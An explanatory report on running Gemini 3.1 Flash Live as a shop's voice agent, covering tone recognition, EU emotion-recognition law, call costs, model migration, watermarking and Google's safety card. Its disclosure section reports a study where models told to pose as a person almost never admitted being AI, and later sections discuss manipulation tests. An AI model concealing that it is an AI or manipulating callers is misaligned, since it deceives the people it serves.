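If the listener is right about 50 times out of 100, the tone isn't changing the replies. Luck is an unlikely explanation only if the listener guesses correctly at least 61 times.

The new sessions matter because the task is much easier when a model can compare two versions of a sentence. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, asked models to pick the better reply to a recording. Gemini 3 Pro was right 55.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, when it heard only one version, as it would from a real customer. It was right 84.3% of the time when it heard both versions and had to match them to two replies.

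Miller and colleagues also separate hearing the tone, knowing the right reply and combining the two. Their scheme can tell the shop what to fix:

| Names the tone | Picks the right reply when told the tone | Gets it right in the call | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Ask the customer directly; don't rely on tone |
| Yes | No | No | Write a clearer rule |
| Yes | Yes | No | State the rule for that exact situation, then test again |
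| Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep the setup and test harder recordings |

Having a model describe the caller's tone before it acts barely helped with the problem in the third row, though Mangla tried this on only one model. That model tended to understate what it heard, for example by describing a sobbing caller as "stressed and weary".

The neutral recordings show whether a new rule makes the agent too suspicious. When Bartelds and colleagues told GPT Realtime 2 to pay attention to the voice, it escalated the calm customer's transfer in three of five runs, as often as it escalated the frightened customer's.

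### Can a voice show what someone feels?

Most of these experiments compare the model's answer with the tone an actor or speech synthesizer was meant to produce. Psychologists disagree about the harder question of whether an ordinary person's voice reveals a real feeling.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues set out the sceptical case in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on faces. A scowl is good evidence of anger only if angry people scowl reliably, people who aren't angry scowl rarely, and both hold across cultures and situations. The review found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they often don't, and they also scowl when concentrating. The same argument applies to voices, since a customer may speak loudly because of anger, bad hearing or a passing truck.

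The other side goes back to Paul Ekman's theory that people everywhere can recognize the expressions of some emotions. For voices, Scherer, Banse and Wallbott (2001) played nonsense speech by German actors to listeners in nine countries. The listeners identified the emotion 66% of the time, far above chance, though accuracy was lower among those whose languages were less like German. Cowen, Laukka and colleagues (2019) found that listeners in the US and India could distinguish at least 12 emotions from the way people spoke. Researchers on this side argue that the critics are attacking a crude version of the theory, in which there are only a handful of emotions and each has one fixed expression.

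Both sides have good evidence, partly because they are answering different questions. The studies with actors show that people largely agree on what a voice *sounds* like. They don't show that people feel the way they sound, because the actors were performing. The pain recordings come closer to testing this because the speakers reported what they felt. A classifier that used only acoustic measurements was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The voice carried some information, but far too little to be confident about any one caller.

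The shop's agent can avoid most of the problem by asking what the customer wants instead of naming an emotion. "Would another day suit you better?" works whether the customer is annoyed, tired or just has a flat voice. "I can hear that you're angry" could be wrong, and would probably irritate them even if it were right.

### What EU law allows

The sceptics' concerns also appear in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, which cites the limited reliability of emotion recognition and the differences between cultures and individuals. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the voice. Detecting that someone is whispering or has raised their voice doesn't count unless the system uses this to infer an emotion. Detecting pain or tiredness doesn't count either, because the Act treats them as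 physical states.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to an emotion recognition system | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for permitted systems, such as risk management and human oversight | Originally 2 August 2026; EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 |

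The EU AI Act allows a call center to score its callers' emotions. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission discusses a nearly identical example and concludes that tracking customers' anger or impatience isn't banned. But the company now has to tell callers clearly about the scoring, no later than when it starts. This is separate from telling them that the voice is artificial. EU data protection law also applies, so the company needs a legal basis for processing the recordings.

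A call center breaks the law if it scores its staff on how cheerful or irritated they sound, even if they consent. For a large company, the fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training only if the results don't reach the personnel department or affect the employee's job. Under the guidelines, the safety exception is also narrow and doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or burnout.

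If a recording has both voices on one track, a system meant to score customers' emotions may score employees' as well, so the company should analyze only the caller's side. Ranking employees by how angry their customers sound may fall outside the ban because it doesn't infer the employees' own emotions, but it does evaluate their work, which the Act lists as a high-risk use.

The guidelines don't treat text as biometric data, so inferring anger from a written transcript alone falls outside the ban. A company using a native audio model would have trouble relying on this, because the model receives the voice. Such models often ignore the tone, but whether the ban applies depends on the company's purpose.

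The hardware shop's agent probably isn't an emotion recognition system if it is just generally polite. An instruction to transfer anyone who sounds angry brings it much closer to being one, so the shop should tell callers about it or use a rule based on their words instead. A school faces stricter limits, and would probably be breaking the ban if it made students use a voice tutor that slowed down whenever they sounded frustrated. The tutor could do almost the same thing legally by slowing down after two wrong answers.

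## What a call costs and how to move to a newer model

A ten-minute delivery call with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live costs about 11 cents if Google bills each second of speech once, and about 56 cents if it bills the whole conversation again at every turn. Google Cloud's published rule is the second one. The newer Live models have the same token prices, so cost is no reason to stay on a preview model that Google has already replaced twice.

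### Launch prices

Google listed these prices on launch day, in US dollars per million tokens.

| | 2.5 Flash Native Audio | 3.1 Flash Live | 3.1 Flash Live, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in | $0.50 | $0.75 | |
| Audio in | $3.00 | $3.00 | $0.005 |
| Video in | $3.00 | $1.00 | $0.002 |
| Text out, including thinking | $2.00 | $4.50 | |
| Audio out | $12.00 | $12.00 | $0.018 |

The audio prices didn't change from the previous model. Text became more expensive, but a phone call uses little of it. At 25 tokens per second, a minute of the agent's speech is 1,500 tokens, which costs the 1.8 cents listed in the table.

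Google lists video at 0.2 cents per minute, which doesn't match its other figures. Google Cloud counts 258 tokens per image, so a minute at one frame per second should cost about 1.5 cents, nearly eight times the listed price. Either 3.1 Flash Live used far fewer tokens per frame, or one of the figures is wrong.

Google also offered a free tier with lower limits. Google uses content from that tier to improve its products, so the shop should keep real customers' calls off it. Google Search grounding is free for the first 5,000 prompts a month, shared across all Gemini 3 models, and then costs 1.4 cents per search. One customer question can trigger several searches.

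### The bill for a ten-minute call

Suppose the call has twenty turns of 30 seconds each. In every turn, the customer and the agent each speak for 15 seconds, or 375 tokens. The shop's instructions and function descriptions take up another 1,000 text tokens.

Under Google Cloud's rules for the Live API, a turn is one user input and the model's response, and the customer pays for everything in the context window at each turn. By the twentieth turn, the shop has paid for the opening "Hello" twenty times. Each turn adds 750 tokens of speech to the history, so the speech that Google bills again comes to:

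750 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 750 × 190 = 142,500 tokens

| | Google bills each token once | Google bills the history every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's speech | $0.023 | $0.023 |
| Agent's speech | $0.090 | $0.090 |
| Instructions and functions | $0.001 | $0.015 |
| Earlier speech, billed again | | $0.428 |
| **Total** | **$0.11** | **$0.56** |

This assumes Google charges for the agent's earlier speech as audio input. For 1,000 calls a month, the shop would pay about $113 or $555, not including the phone line or any partner's fees.

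The higher total may not have applied to 3.1 Flash Live in the Gemini API. Google Cloud's rules cover only its own platform, and the launch price page doesn't mention repeated billing. Google gives a flat price per minute for another Live API model, 3.5 Live Translate, but translation depends much less on the earlier conversation. The shop should budget for 56 cents and then check the token count the server reports for a real call.

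Under the more expensive rule, a twenty-minute call at the same pace would cost about $2.01, more than three and a half times as much as the ten-minute one. Extra turns also cost more late in a call. If the television triggers a false turn after nine and a half minutes, Google bills about 14,000 tokens of history again, which adds over 4 cents even if the agent says almost nothing.

Many text models reduce this cost with caching, a discount on input the model has already processed. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google Cloud charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. 3.1 Flash Live doesn't support caching, so the shop pays full price for its history.

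Transcripts and thinking add smaller amounts. Google Cloud charges for transcripts as text output, which would come to about a cent for ten minutes of ordinary speech. If the model used 500 thinking tokens per reply, the twenty replies would add another 4.5 cents.

### Compression and video

Context compression on its default settings wouldn't reduce this bill, because it starts at about 105,000 tokens and the whole call uses only 16,000. With the much lower thresholds in Google's sample code, compression would cut the bill by 16 cents, to about 40 cents, but that saving isn't worth the risk that the agent forgets the order number.

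Video makes a much bigger difference. Video sessions longer than two minutes need compression, so the video rows below assume the default settings and one frame per second throughout.

| Ten-minute call | Google bills each token once | Google bills the history every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, default compression or none | $0.11 | $0.56 |
| Audio, sample compression values | $0.11 | $0.40 |
| Audio and video, at $0.002 per minute | $0.13 | $0.77 |
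| Audio and video, at 258 tokens per frame | $0.27 | $1.70 |

A customer with a broken hinge can usually send one photo at the start of the call instead of filming for ten minutes. The photo would cost about half a cent, even if Google billed it again in all twenty turns.

A cascade avoids most of the repeated cost because it can store the conversation as text, which takes far fewer tokens than sound. The shop could have used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to listen and write the replies, and 2.5 Flash TTS to read them aloud. At Google's launch-day prices, the same ten minutes would have cost about 9 cents if synthesized speech also uses 25 tokens per second. Replies would be slower, but the saving might justify that for long calls.

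### Prices for the newer models and a rival

Google Cloud charges the same for Gemini 3.8 Live as Google charged for 3.1 Flash Live at launch, for every input and output type they share. Gemini 4 Live's token prices match 3.8 Live's, according to Google's release notes as copied by Releasebot. The delivery call would therefore cost the same on all three models if they used the same number of tokens.

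They probably won't. If Gemini 4 Live's usual openers added two seconds of speech to each of twenty replies, the call would cost 1.2 cents more, plus a little extra each time Google bills for the conversation history. Background reasoning also uses thinking tokens. But a model that finishes the job in eight turns instead of twelve saves far more than the openers cost.

Maxim, an AI software company, lists OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2.1-mini on Microsoft's Azure platform at $0.60 per million text input tokens, 20% below Google's $0.75. Text input makes up less than 3% of the 56-cent bill, so a 20% discount on it would save only 0.3 cents. To compare the cost of a call on the two models, the shop also needs OpenAI's audio prices and its rules for billing earlier turns.

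### What preview status meant for a business

Google warns that preview models have stricter rate limits and may change before they become stable. It can also withdraw them quickly. It gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview eleven days between deprecation and shutdown, from 26 February to 9 March. A user in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, pointed out that Google promises at least two weeks.

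An earlier Live model got more notice, eight weeks, but developers still reported problems. In *Has `gemini-live-2.5-flash-preview` been deprecated?*, a developer reports receiving an email on 14 October 2025 about a shutdown on 9 December, but finding no matching entry on Google's deprecations page or in its changelog. In *Critical Regression in native-audio-preview & Deprecation Confusion for Dec 9, 2025* (2025), another developer says their service was stable on the old model but had severe stability problems on the recommended replacement, with less than two weeks left before the shutdown.

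For these reasons, some companies wouldn't put 3.1 Flash Live in front of customers. In August 2026, one of them, which was running the 2.5 native audio model on Vertex AI, asked in *GA / Production Release Timeline for gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview on Vertex AI* for a production date and whether the production model would be named `gemini-3.1-flash-live`. No such model appeared, and in September Google released Gemini 3.8 Live straight into general availability.

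A company still on 2.5 has about a week left to move, unless Google has extended the deadline. In May, Google Cloud's *model versions* page listed 13 December 2026 as the model's retirement date. Requests to a retired model typically fail with a 404 error.

General availability doesn't guarantee that a model will last long either. On 18 September, Google wrote that its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would continue until further notice. On 2 November, it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, giving businesses 29 days to prepare before it began sending requests for those models to newer ones on 1 December.

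### Has Google shut the model down?

Google appears not to have shut down 3.1 Flash Live or announced a shutdown date as of early December 2026. oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* (2026), a Japanese list compiled from the companies' deprecation pages and current on 29 November, doesn't include the model among the shutdowns due by early February 2027. Releasebot's copy of Google's release notes has no shutdown notice for it between 27 October and 3 December.

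One third-party listing gives 17 November 2026 as the shutdown date, but this is probably a mix-up. Firerun's *Gemini Speech Preview Dies Nov. 17, and Its Successor Returns WAV* (2026) reports that Firebase set that date for shutting down `gemini-3.1-flash-tts-preview`, a speech-synthesis model with a similar name.

The shop should still plan for a shutdown at two weeks' notice. Google could also redirect requests to a newer model, as it did with the 2.5 text models. For a voice agent, this could be worse than an error, because the new model might handle function calls and thinking settings differently without the shop knowing. An automatic test call every morning would catch both problems.

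### Moving to 3.8 Live or 4 Live

Gemini 3.8 Live is the sensible first choice for a simple delivery line because it is generally available and completes short tasks well. A shop with complicated refund rules should also test 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. Gemini 4 Live looks better than either on hard calls, but it only came out on 2 December and Google doesn't label it as generally available in its release notes, so the shop should confirm its status before relying on it.

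1. **Save results from the old model.** Run the test clips for noise, pauses and tone on 3.1 Flash Live, and keep the recordings, function calls, timings and token counts. Once Google shuts the model down, the shop can't go back for a baseline.

2. **Change the model name.** The new names are `gemini-3.8-live`, `gemini-3.8-live-extended-thinking` and `gemini-4-live`. A shop that uses a framework should first check that its version supports the new model.

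3. **Correct the thinking setting.** Remove it for 3.8 Live, and raise it above minimal for 4 Live only if the calls need multi-step reasoning. With Extended Thinking, the program also has to check the session's status, a field called `interaction_status` with the values `IN_PROGRESS` and `IDLE`, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026).

4. **Protect the booking function.** For 3.8 Live, mark `move_delivery` as `BLOCKING`. On 4 Live, background calls come with the higher thinking levels, and the shop should test the booking at the level it plans to use.

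5. **Look for old workarounds.** If a developer left in a `generate_reply()` call that LiveKit's plugin ignored with 3.1, and added a second way to greet customers, both could work on the new model, and customers would hear two greetings. 4 Live also has a new command, `send_context_update`, for changing instructions and functions during a session. It's better to adopt that after the move, so that any new fault has fewer possible causes.

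6. **Run the same clips again.** Google says 4 Live has better voice activity detection for phone calls, so the silence limit that suited 3.1 may now be too long or too short. The shop should also time the first useful word, listen to the voice over a real phone line, and check that the agent waits for a yes before booking. These tests need a copy of the order database, or two models could both move a real customer's fence panels.

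7. **Send a few real calls to the new model.** Start with about 5% and choose the model once, when the call begins, because a program can't switch models when it resumes a session. In the phone program, `answer` would set `phone.model = None` at the start and pass `choose_model(phone)` to `connect` in place of `MODEL`:

```python
import random

def choose_model(phone, share=0.05):
    if phone.model is None:              # choose once per call
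        phone.model = ("gemini-3.8-live" if random.random() < share
                       else "gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview")
    return phone.model
```

8. **Compare outcomes, then increase the share.** The most useful measure is the percentage of calls in which the database shows the change the customer wanted and the customer doesn't have to call back. If 3.1 gets 75% right and the new model 90%, about 100 calls on each should usually be enough to show the difference. Telling 90% from 92% would take over 3,000 calls on each, and a small shop shouldn't wait for that.

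During the comparison, the shop can return to 3.1 Flash Live by setting `share` to zero. That only works while Google keeps the old model running, so the permanent fallback should be a person or a voicemail box. The same fallback covers calls when a prepaid balance runs out and Google's API returns a "payment required" error. Google advises users who get this error to add credit or turn on automatic top-ups.

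## Disclosure, watermarking and safety checks

Google promoted Gemini 3.1 Flash Live partly on how natural it sounds, and some writers covering the launch worried that people would find it harder to tell they were talking to a machine. Google puts an inaudible watermark in all the model's speech, which can help someone check a recording afterwards. The watermark doesn't alert a customer during a call, so a business using the model has to tell them they are talking to a machine. EU law has generally required this disclosure since August 2026.

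### Can people hear the difference?

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners correctly identified an AI-generated voice as AI only about 60% of the time. About 80% of the time, they thought an AI copy of someone's voice and the real voice belonged to the same person.

Listeners can learn more about whether a speaker is human from a conversation than from the voice alone. Li, Gao and colleagues (*Human or Machine?*, 2026) recorded people talking to nine speech-to-speech systems, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds, and asked 397 listeners to judge whether one of the speakers was human.

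| Speaker | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Real people, in English | 87% |
| Real people, in Chinese | 70% |
| Scripts read by speech-synthesis programs | 36% |
| The nine speech-to-speech systems | 7% to 31% |

The systems made sense and remembered what the other person had said. They were recognizable as AI by their regular rhythm, lack of "um" and breathing sounds, and excessive enthusiasm. When someone mentioned a five-day trip to Korea, a system might reply, "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

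These results may overstate how easily people could spot 3.1 Flash Live. The listeners knew that some of the speakers were machines, whereas a customer phoning a shop may not suspect that they are talking to one. Li and colleagues also finished collecting judgments in September 2025, six months before Google released the model.

Evening out the pauses, however, removed a useful clue. 3.1 Flash Live replies much more slowly than a person, though the clue is weaker for Gemini 4 Live, which has a shorter delay.

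*The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) includes comments from people who had just finished a live video call with an AI agent. One who noticed within ten seconds called it "super laggy", while another "didn't realize at all".

Experience with AI seems to help people recognize AI voices. In Li and colleagues' test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, and the least familiar 64.2%. Brief training may not be enough, though. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that it changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but didn't make listeners any better at identifying those voices.

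### How SynthID marks speech, and who can check it

SynthID is Google DeepMind's watermark for AI-generated media. Google DeepMind described the audio version when it introduced it for music:

1. SynthID converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, an image of how the frequencies in the sound change over time.
2. It adds the watermark to the spectrogram.
3. It converts the spectrogram back into sound, in a way that keeps the watermark inaudible.

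Wu and Ding say that all audio from 3.1 Flash Live carries this watermark, but they don't explain how Google adds it to speech that the model is still generating. Watermarking probably doesn't slow the reply. ElevenLabs also uses SynthID, and Fletcher reports in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that it added nothing to the time before the first data arrives.

When 3.1 Flash Live came out, only selected testers could use SynthID Detector, Google's website for checking content for its watermark. Kohli (2026) announced the public version on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. People can also check a clip by uploading it to Gemini, Search or Chrome, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

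The website accepts six audio formats, including MP3, WAV and M4A, and shows which parts of a recording carry the watermark. In a recorded delivery call, it should mark only the agent's side. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google limits daily checks and bans automated bulk checks, so a phone company couldn't use the website to screen calls.

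Google says false alarms are very rare, so a positive result is strong evidence. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the website recognizes media only from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple due to join, and would normally find no watermark in a voice from another company's model. Damage to the recording can also hide the watermark.

### What a phone line does to a watermark

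Google DeepMind says the audio watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and speed changes. But Rijo reports that, according to the website's FAQ, heavy compression and editing make detection less accurate. Google hasn't published detection rates for 3.1 Flash Live's speech after it has been transmitted over a phone call.

According to *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026), other existing methods for watermarking finished speech fail when the sound goes through noise-removal software or a neural codec, which compresses speech into a compact code and then rebuilds it. Some calling apps process sound in similar ways.

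Re-recording can also ruin a watermark. *SoK* (2025) played watermarked speech through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a microphone, much as a customer might put the shop on speakerphone and record the call with another device. For seven of the nine watermarks tested, the detector then read the hidden bits about as accurately as guessing, which gives 50%. With the microphone 2.5 to 5 meters away, accuracy was below 60% for most watermarks. The test used only five samples of each watermark, but the drop was large.

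None of this shows how SynthID would perform, but the shop can test it. It could upload three versions of each of ten agent replies to SynthID Detector: the original, a recording from the phone line, and a recording of a speakerphone across the room. Thirty uploads may take a few days because of the daily limit. The shop should also keep the original audio of any call that might lead to a dispute, since Google recommends checking the highest-quality file available.

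### Why the customer needs to be told

To check for the watermark, a customer would have to record the agent and upload the file, and by then they may already have given their address. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that watermarking systems typically check offline, so they can't verify a speaker during a call. *CallShield* (2026) adds that some systems need higher audio quality than a phone line provides.

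Faster checking wouldn't solve the problem of fraud either. A fraudster can use a model that doesn't add a watermark, and a check that finds no watermark might then reassure the victim.

Hao and colleagues instead mark the speech of real people. The caller's phone emits ultrasound, detects how it reflects off the moving mouth and jaw, and hides a matching pattern in the caller's speech. The other phone checks for the pattern. This adds less than 0.2 seconds of delay, but both people need the app. A missing pattern would be weak evidence that a voice is synthetic unless most people used the app.

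A spoken disclosure works on any phone. A customer who hears "You're speaking to an AI assistant" can decide what to share, repeat the order number more carefully or ask for a person. The disclosure doesn't stop fraudsters, who will leave it out.

The shop shouldn't rely on the model to make this disclosure. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) asked several AI models questions such as "Are you a human?" under different instructions, but didn't test Gemini.

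| Instructions to the model | How often text models said they were AI |
|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | Almost always, for most models |
| Play a named person | Under 50%, for most models |
| Play a person and never admit to being AI | Under 1.5%, for every model |

When the instructions included an order to hide being an AI, adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" still left disclosure below 25%. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, so these figures may not apply to voice models. "You are Jane from the deliveries desk" still looks like a risky instruction. The shop should test its agent by asking whether it's human in twenty different ways, using the instructions it runs with real customers.

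### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required that people be told they are dealing with an AI system no later than the first interaction, unless this is already obvious. That exception becomes harder for businesses to rely on as Google's voices improve.

The duty falls on the provider of the system. If the shop builds the agent and runs it under its own name, the provider is probably the shop rather than Google. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small businesses.

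The Act also requires providers of systems that generate speech to mark the audio so that software can identify it as AI-generated. SynthID can help providers do this, but it doesn't replace telling customers that they are talking to an AI. If the system also recognizes emotions, customers need a separate notice about that.

The main US federal law on automated calls, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, restricts calls made with an artificial or prerecorded voice. On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The restrictions apply to whoever places the call, so they don't cover an AI voice that answers when a customer phones a shop.

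| Law | Customer phones the shop | Agent phones the customer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, since August 2026 | Disclose the AI at the start | Disclose the AI at the start |
| US federal call rules, covering AI voices since February 2024 | No duty | Get any consent needed, name the business at the start and give a phone number |
| Utah, since May 2024 | Disclose the AI if clearly asked | Disclose the AI if clearly asked |
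| Maine, since September 2025 | Disclose the AI if customers could take it for a person | Disclose the AI if customers could take it for a person |

The consent needed to call a US customer's mobile phone depends on the purpose of the call. Giving a number with an order is generally enough for a message about that delivery, but under FCC rules a call promoting a sale needs written consent. Customers can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the law, but it would be hard to argue that a synthetic voice is not "artificial" under the law.

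In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring AI callers to disclose that they are AI as well as name the business they are calling for. A shop planning outgoing calls should check whether the FCC has adopted that rule.

California's BOT Act, in force since July 2019, bans using a bot to deceive people online about its identity in order to sell them something. The law matters more for a voice assistant on a shop's website than for one on its phone line.

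The simplest policy is to make the same disclosure on every call, wherever the customer is: "You're speaking to the shop's AI assistant. You can ask for a person at any time." The phone program should play this as a recording before it connects the customer to the model, so that the model can't skip it or stop partway through when the customer coughs. The program should play the recording again when a conversation resumes after a dropped call.

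### Google's argument that the model is safe

The model card's case on severe risks has three steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's most capable model at the time, did not reach any of the company's critical capability levels.
2. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro.
3. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is therefore unlikely to reach any of those levels.

A critical capability level is the point at which a model without safeguards could increase the risk of severe harm. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), these levels cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

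Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the critical level in each area. The model passed the early-warning threshold only for cyberattacks, where further tests put it below the critical level. Google was testing its own product, but the results at least provide specific evidence.

**Flash Live is less capable.** Google DeepMind doesn't name the assessments behind this claim, but it is very plausible for reasoning, since even the older Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Flash Live on Audio MultiChallenge. The argument works well for weapons design, hacking and AI research, which depend mostly on knowledge and reasoning.

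It works less well for manipulation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro outputs only text, while Flash Live can speak and is more capable in that respect. Flash Live could be more persuasive despite its weaker reasoning if its voice made people trust it.

In Google's manipulation tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed people's beliefs more than a non-AI baseline did, with an odds ratio of up to 3.6. If the baseline changed the minds of 20 people in 100, a ratio of 3.6 would mean the model changed the minds of about 47. Google DeepMind says this result was below its early-warning threshold but doesn't give the threshold, so it's unclear how much a voice could add to the effect before reaching it.

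Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated three weeks after the launch, lists "modality" (the form of input and output, such as text or speech) among the characteristics that help determine whether a new version has meaningfully different capabilities. The Flash Live card doesn't discuss whether speech changes the risk.

The framework also sets a high threshold for manipulation. A model reaches the critical level only if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, adding to expected harm at a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and the research "nascent". Making a lonely user dependent on Gemini Live, or talking a customer into an expensive warranty, would fall well short of it. Google's conclusion about Flash Live could therefore be correct without covering the harms people are most likely to encounter.

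### Persuasion and emotional reliance

The evidence that speech is more persuasive than text is still thin. Gausen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Voorveld and colleagues in which spoken AI replies persuaded people more than the same content in writing. They also cite Phang and colleagues (2025), who analyzed ChatGPT use and found more emotional and social cues in voice conversations. That could mean that voice encourages attachment, or that people who want company choose voice.

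An experiment can separate the two by randomly assigning people to voice or text. Fang and colleagues (2025) did this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, with 981 people using ChatGPT for four weeks. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and emotional dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with a neutral-sounding voice. In both voice and text, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way around.

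These results suggest that the amount of use matters, and that a test lasting a few minutes could miss the problem. They don't support a general claim that voice is more harmful, and they come from other models. In March 2026, Gausen and colleagues still saw "clear gaps" in what researchers knew about how people experience systems that listen and speak at once.

The risk for the hardware shop is small, because its calls are short and few customers will phone every day. Persuasion could matter if the shop tells the agent to sell add-ons. The agent should then state the price plainly and accept the first "no". Emotional reliance is a bigger concern for Gemini Live, which Google promoted for longer conversations and which isn't limited to one topic.

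### What the card publishes about voice

Google DeepMind's safety policies for the model cover six kinds of harmful content in both speech and text, including hate speech, the promotion of suicide and dangerous medical advice. These policies concern what the model says, and a user can become dependent on a voice model even if it follows them.

The card describes automated tests, human evaluations and attempts by testers to make the model misbehave, but gives no safety scores from any of them. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports changes in safety scores for text, multilingual and image prompts, but not for audio.

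| Question about the voice model | Result in the Flash Live card |
|---|---|
| Can it follow a recorded conversation, solve spoken puzzles and make function calls? | Three benchmark scores |
| Does it refuse harmful requests as often in speech as in text? | None |
| Does it admit to being AI when a caller asks? | None |
| Is it more persuasive aloud than in writing? | None |
| Do regular users become emotionally dependent on it? | None |

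Google could answer the question about persuasion fairly easily, because it already has a manipulation test for text. It could have Flash Live make the same arguments aloud to one group and in writing to another, then compare how many people in each changed their minds. Measuring emotional dependence would take weeks of follow-up, as in Fang and colleagues' experiment, and Google replaced 3.1 Flash Live less than six months after releasing it.
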